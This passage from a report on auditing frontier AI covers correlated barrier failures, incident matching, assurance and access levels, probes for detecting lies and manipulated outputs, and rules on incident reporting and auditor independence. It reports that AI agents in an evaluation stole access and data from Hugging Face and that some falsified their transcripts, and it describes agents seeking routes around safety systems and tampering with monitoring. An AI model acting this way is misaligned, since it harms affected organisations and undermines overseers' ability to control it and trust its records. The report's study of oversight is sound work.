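P(all three fail) = βq + (1 − βq) × r³, where r = (q − βq) / (1 − βq)

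The first term is the chance of the shared cause, and r is the chance that a barrier fails without it. Each barrier still fails 5% of the time in every row of this table:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that all three barriers fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0125% (1 in 8,000) |
| 10% | 0.51% (1 in 196) |
| 50% | 2.5% (1 in 40) |
| 100% | 5% (1 in 20) |

If only a tenth of each barrier's failures have a common cause, a leak through all three barriers becomes about 41 times as likely as it would be if they failed independently. Adding a fourth barrier with the same weakness would reduce the chance only from 1 in 196 to 1 in 200. With four independent barriers, the chance would be 1 in 160,000.

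The analyst needs to know how barriers fail together, and testing each one separately doesn't show this. For example, Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the UN brief as finding that the Hugging Face incident exposed failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response at once.

The result also depends on how many agents get this far. If each of 100 agents has a 0.5% chance of causing a leak and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. Bouke points out that if the runs are dependent, the chance can only be bounded between that of a single run and the sum for all of them, here 0.5% and 50%.

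### From near misses to an accident rate

Precursors can also help estimate the rate of an accident that has never happened. Suppose a developer finds 20 of these scripts in a million runs, and no leaks. By the rule of three, the absence of leaks shows only that the rate is below about three per million runs. Multiplying the 20 scripts by the 0.51% chance of a leak gives a much lower estimate, about 0.1 leaks per million runs.

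The accuracy of this estimate depends on the barrier model. The estimate would be 0.0025 per million if the barriers were independent and 1 per million if they were completely dependent, a 400-fold range. It also leaves out near misses that nobody noticed and leaks that start in a different way.

Published work on AI already contains much of what this kind of analysis needs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites two 2025 proposals that adapt risk-management practices from nuclear power and aviation to frontier AI. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on near misses and accident precursors. Bouke's model is closest to the calculation above because it separates an agent's out-of-scope attempt from the chance that the environment lets it succeed. An analyst could hold the attempt fixed and estimate the rest, although Bouke uses the model to find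 gaps in published records, not to score individual near misses.

The necessary data are scarce, since most of the sources in Kumar and colleagues' registry don't say whether a guardrail worked.

### Moving a lesson from one system to another

When investigators find a faulty valve in one aircraft, regulators can order checks on every aircraft with the same valve. AI incidents rarely involve such a clearly defined part, so an auditor has to decide which past incidents are relevant to a new system.

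Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, explain that matching incidents by model name works badly because a popular model accumulates incidents from many unrelated uses, while an incident with a different model may be highly relevant. They describe a method for matching systems by intended use, developed by Trustible, a company that sponsors the AI Incident Database. A language model summarises what the system in each incident was for, as someone might have described it before the failure. Software then compares these summaries with descriptions of a company's own AI uses. An incident in which a coding assistant produced unlicensed code would come up for another company's coding assistant, even if the two ran on different models.

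Kornilova and colleagues warn that the language model may misdescribe a system's purpose, and that finding no match doesn't mean there is no risk. They give no figures for how often the matches are useful.

Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, tested a more detailed method. They collected 10,443 AI products from Product Hunt, a website where companies launch products, and 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository. GPT-4o labelled each one on eight features, such as the type of technology and where people use it. The researchers then trained a model to score how relevant an incident is to a product:

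score = σ(Σ βᵢmᵢ + β_text × text similarity + b)

Here mᵢ is 1 if the product and the incident match on feature i and 0 otherwise, each β is a weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The model learned its weights from 50,000 pairs of products and incidents that GPT-4o had rated for relevance.

To test RiskLens, Tang and colleagues compared its top five incidents for each of 50 new products with those from a simpler method based only on text similarity. They had GPT-4o pick the more relevant incident in each pair, without telling it which method each came from, and it picked the RiskLens incident in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). For a digital wallet, for example, RiskLens returned an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations, while the simpler method returned a dispute over the training data of an image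 generator.

The main weakness of this test is that GPT-4o labelled the features, rated the training pairs and judged the results. RiskLens may therefore have learned to match GPT-4o's relevance ratings rather than actual relevance. One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and a second verified the answers, which matched GPT-4o's on 86% of the pairs. This is reassuring, but neither researcher was independent of the project.

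RiskLens did about as well on products from the following 20 months, winning 128 of 150 comparisons (85.3%). The researchers did not test whether those products later had the kinds of failures RiskLens suggested, which is what an auditor would most want to know.

In a separate study, 21 people with AI experience planned a risk assessment before and after using RiskLens. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures. The study had no control group and nobody else rated the plans, so the improvement may have come from having a second try. Tang and colleagues then used the participants' suggestions to add 13 features. The new version won 224 of 245 comparisons (91.4%), but they had also changed the judging criteria, so the increase may not be due to the new features alone.

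Auditors have reason to be careful with the new version of RiskLens, which gives a match on deployment setting a weight of 0.84, compared with 0.36 for the failure mechanism and 0.21 for the safeguards present. An auditor judging whether a failure could happen again would usually care most about the mechanism and the safeguards. Tang and colleagues themselves say that knowing a safeguard exists doesn't show whether it would interrupt a particular failure. RiskLens is better suited to finding incidents worth reading than to deciding whether they apply.

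### What does not carry over to AI

Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because plants have used similar pumps for decades. An AI model doesn't consist of separate parts with known failure rates, and a developer may replace it within months, so near misses with one version may reveal little about the next. Ziosi and colleagues note that many controls for frontier AI lack evidence from sustained use.

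One reply is that an auditor can still analyse the controls around the model. Network isolation, permissions, credentials and limits on retries are ordinary engineering, and they can stay in place when the model changes. In support, Bouke cites an experiment in which researchers varied the pressure on agents to reach a goal, the strength of the constraints and the opportunity to do harm across 1,800 runs. Agents caused effects outside their limits only when the constraints were weakened and the agents had an opportunity to do harm. These effects disappeared when the researchers restored the constraints.

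But how often a control fails depends partly on the model. Unlike a pump, an AI agent can look for ways around a safety system, and a more capable agent may find a route that earlier ones missed. If a new model raised each barrier's chance of failure in the invented example from 5% to 50%, and the barriers failed independently, the chance of all three failing would rise from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 8. An auditor could reuse the map of barriers and their shared weaknesses, but would have to test the barriers again with the new model.

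## What audit proposals and laws require auditors to see and report

Almost every method described so far needs something that only the developer has, such as complete logs, the number of runs or the model itself. The developer can therefore limit what an audit establishes by restricting access, and limits on what the auditor may publish also restrict what the public learns. Researchers have proposed standards for access, and governments have begun to write rules about audits and incident reports.

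### Four levels of assurance

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose differ in how much the auditor checks and how much the auditor takes on trust:

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the audit can detect | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, for a few weeks or months, by sending it queries and reading some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
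| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices, for months, with some access to model internals, logs and staff | Cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3, high | All company activities, over several years, with full access to the models | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
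| AAL-4, very high | The same, continuously, with tamper-evident records and hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

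At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts what the company says about itself. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by rerunning a sample of the company's tests and checking that the audited model is the one in use.

The AAL-1 conclusion only weakly supports an inability argument, because the audit may miss abilities that need skilled elicitation. The audit would also leave out internal models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. An AAL-2 audit might include them, but the auditor presumes that everything the company does is in scope only at AAL-3 and above.

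The levels don't set a minimum probability for an auditor's conclusions. An AAL-3 auditor with full access who observed 100 runs without a failure still couldn't put the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate much below 3%. A reader would need to know both the level of the audit and how much evidence supports each finding.

Brundage and colleagues make two other proposals that are closer to rules of evidence. The first is that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, which leaves the burden of proof with the company. The second is that each conclusion should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and should lapse automatically when those conditions change.

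### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't say exactly what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels, which they match to three standards the Code mentions:

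| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries and outputs, including reasoning traces and versions without safety training | Topics covered in training, system instructions, a description of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also word probabilities and the ability to fine-tune the model | Also detailed testing methods and tool settings | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
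| AL3 | Also full access to the model's internal calculations | Also the contents of datasets and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

The matching reflects their own reading of the Code, and they accept that others may read it differently. They think companies could already provide AL2 without significant security risks. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried the full access of AL3 on a closed model.

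Evaluators have often had much less time than the Code suggests. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators had only a week to test Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't build their own harness or rerun failed tests.

Deeper access can also reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. For example, Jones and colleagues used word probabilities, which AL2 includes, to forecast rare behaviour from small samples.

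### An experiment on access, data and compute

Companies resist giving auditors deep access because it can expose trade secrets, so it would help to know when auditors can work without it. Goyal and colleagues studied this by simulating auditors with different resources. Each auditor was a "probe", a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task.

They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries the probe received and how many parameters the probe had. The parameter count represented the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times with different random settings.

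| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Size of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters |
| Detect manipulated responses | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters |
| Detect lies | Four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

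A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, such as the shares of men and women whose loans it would approve. Goyal and colleagues measured the average error in the probe's estimate of this gap. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

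This is expected, because the gap depends only on the model's outputs. If a model approves half the people in each group and an auditor splits n queries equally between the groups, the standard error of a simple estimate of the gap is 1/√n, or 0.5 with four queries and 0.1 with 100. Seeing how the model reached each answer does little to reduce this sampling error.

In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues chose an input that produced the opposite prediction with similar confidence, to make the substitution hard to notice. They scored the probes by AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

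When the probe had access only to the model's prediction, its AUROC was about 0.50 (chance level), however many queries or parameters it had. Averaged over the other settings, access to the model's raw score added 0.08 and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the first layer added another 0.05. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model.

Access mattered here because the same model produced the false response, so its "yes" or "no" would not look wrong. The internal layers retain traces of the input, and the layer closest to the input probably retains the most. Even with access, the average AUROC was only about 0.69. The simulated developer also handed over the genuine internal calculations for the substituted input. A developer that could fabricate those too would be harder to catch.

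To test lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used replies from models told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. More data partly made up for missing access. AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer.

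The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model under pressure chooses a different answer from its usual one, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data often made the probes slightly worse on new kinds of lies, perhaps because they had learned details specific to the original kind.

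The drop in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.67 would make a flag from the probe much weaker evidence of a lie. Suppose the probe's scores for lies and honest replies follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the auditor sets the cut-off midway between their means. With an AUROC of 0.99, the probe would flag 95% of lies and 5% of honest replies, so a flag would have a likelihood ratio of 19. With 0.67, it would flag about 62% of lies and 38% of honest replies, for a ratio of 1.6.

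### How far the results extend to frontier models

The fairness result probably generalizes most widely, because it follows from the definition of a fairness gap. The exact numbers don't generalize, since each classifier had only five inputs and used synthetic data. The manipulation result also supports the general point that an auditor who sees only plausible outputs may be unable to tell whether they came from the right input.

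The lie-detection result is closer to a frontier audit but still far from one. The researchers knew which replies were lies and could train the probes on them, whereas an auditor usually has no such labels for the deception that matters. The replies were also answers to short questions, and an agent that falsifies its logs during a days-long task may behave quite differently. Even among these four models, a probe given only the text of the replies scored from 0.78 to 0.91, so the access an auditor needs may differ between models.

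Goyal and colleagues' charts of the trade-offs between resources show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which makes the probes look somewhat better than they would in a typical run. But better methods might achieve more with the same resources. The experiment also left out documents, logs and training data. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

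They conclude that auditors and companies can sometimes trade one resource for another. Charnock and colleagues are more sceptical and argue that some weaknesses are very hard to find without access to the model's internals, whatever else the evaluator receives. The experiment gives some support to both views. More queries can replace access when the auditor wants an average of the outputs, but bare predictions did not help detect manipulation, however many the auditor had.

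### What the rules say about evidence

A law can require a developer to report incidents or to undergo an audit without saying how good the evidence must be. The main rules and proposals in Europe, California and Washington differ in which of these they address:

| Rule | Main duty | What it specifies about evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories give outside evaluators appropriate access | At least 20 business days for most evaluations |
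| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Which incidents count |
| California's SB 813 (2026) | The state sets up a system of independent verification organisations, which developers may use voluntarily | The expertise these organisations need |
| California's AB 1405 (2026) | The state keeps a registry of AI auditors | Standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity |
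| FRONTIER Act (proposed in Congress) | Frontier developers undergo audits | Oversight would sit in a civilian-led federal framework |
| White House accord (2026) | Companies voluntarily commit to independent evaluation, among other measures | Nothing on how to conduct the evaluation |

None of the provisions in this table sets a standard of proof. The Code comes closest because it sets a minimum testing time, which affects how much a negative result can show. But it does not specify what an auditor may conclude after finding nothing in 20 days. The EU's AI Act itself also requires companies to report certain serious incidents.

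California's SB 813 and AB 1405 concern the auditors more than the evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both in September 2026, according to CIO Dive. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes its framework as voluntary, gives a starting date of 1 January, and calls it the first AI safety law of its kind in the country. The state has until January 2028 to certify organisations that can test frontier models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Until it does, developers can't cite a verdict from a state-certified organisation or be blamed for lacking one.

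The federal government also reviews models before release, but outsiders can't tell what passing means. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies will see the details of the administration's voluntary framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do this work "where it can be seen and questioned". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes a critic from the R Street Institute, a think tank, who calls the framework a "de facto licensing regime".

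Officials told the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Companies can also decline voluntary reviews. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

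### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", according to the local news site Mission Local.

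The law's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. The agents stole access and data, but nobody was physically hurt. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an amendment narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. That change excludes many near misses, which precursor analysis depends on.

The definition does include deception that raises catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to elicit it. Goyal and colleagues and Mission Local both attribute the outcome partly to the attack having happened during an evaluation. That explanation isn't entirely convincing, because ExploitGym wasn't designed to elicit the falsified transcripts that some agents produced. Arguably, the exception did not apply, and the question was whether the deception raised catastrophic risk enough to count.

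Under either reading, an auditor should not treat a lack of SB 53 reports as evidence that a developer has had no serious incidents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, also said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits of leading AI companies, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, believes the bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

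### Who pays for an audit

An auditor who depends on a developer for money has a reason not to upset it. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors would also have to avoid relying on a single client and wait before moving between industry and auditing jobs. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor.

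Current practice falls short of this. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 in free credits to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts, according to The Next Web. The computing for one six-day investigation therefore cost about as much as Brundage and colleagues expect a whole AAL-1 audit to cost. The credits let METR read far more transcripts than it otherwise could have, and they don't show that it was biased. But a company that supplies the computing can also limit how much an investigator analyses.

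Nobody has settled where other funding would come from. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian as saying evaluators need a viable business model. Most evaluators are nonprofits, and the companies they examine are among the richest in the industry.

### Who may change the report

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But as of 5 October both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publications, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

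Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

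The companies legitimately worry that an evaluator could carry trade secrets to a rival, but judging a model's risk may require the same information. A contract that Reuters saw bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, so what the evaluator can publish depends heavily on how the company defines "confidential".

If a company can veto an auditor's findings, a report of no problems is weaker evidence that the model is safe, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious problem, and an audit would find it 80% of the time. If the auditor can publish freely and reports no problem, the chance of one falls to about 5%. If the company would remove half of all findings of a serious problem without a trace, the same report lowers the chance only to about 13%, even though the auditor's work is equally good.

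Requiring auditors to mark each redaction would partly make up for the information lost to redaction, because readers could then tell a clean report from a censored one. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter, written by evaluators, to ask for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

### How developers have responded to outside findings

The public evidence comes from a few cases, most of them involving METR. METR expected Anthropic to revise its risk report after the review. OpenAI supplied more of the Hugging Face transcripts after METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, pointed out gaps. Both cases are signs that outside criticism can improve the evidence.

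The Hugging Face investigation also shows the limits of a voluntary arrangement. According to Reuters, the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by the findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But emphasis affects what readers remember, and readers can't compare the published report with the draft.

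In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputes this and said at the time that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI named four organisations the following month.

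The public record doesn't show whose account is right, but the dispute could affect future audits either way. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. An AAL-2 audit relies partly on staff interviews, and if employees think they could lose their jobs for answering frankly, an auditor learns less when they say they have no concerns.
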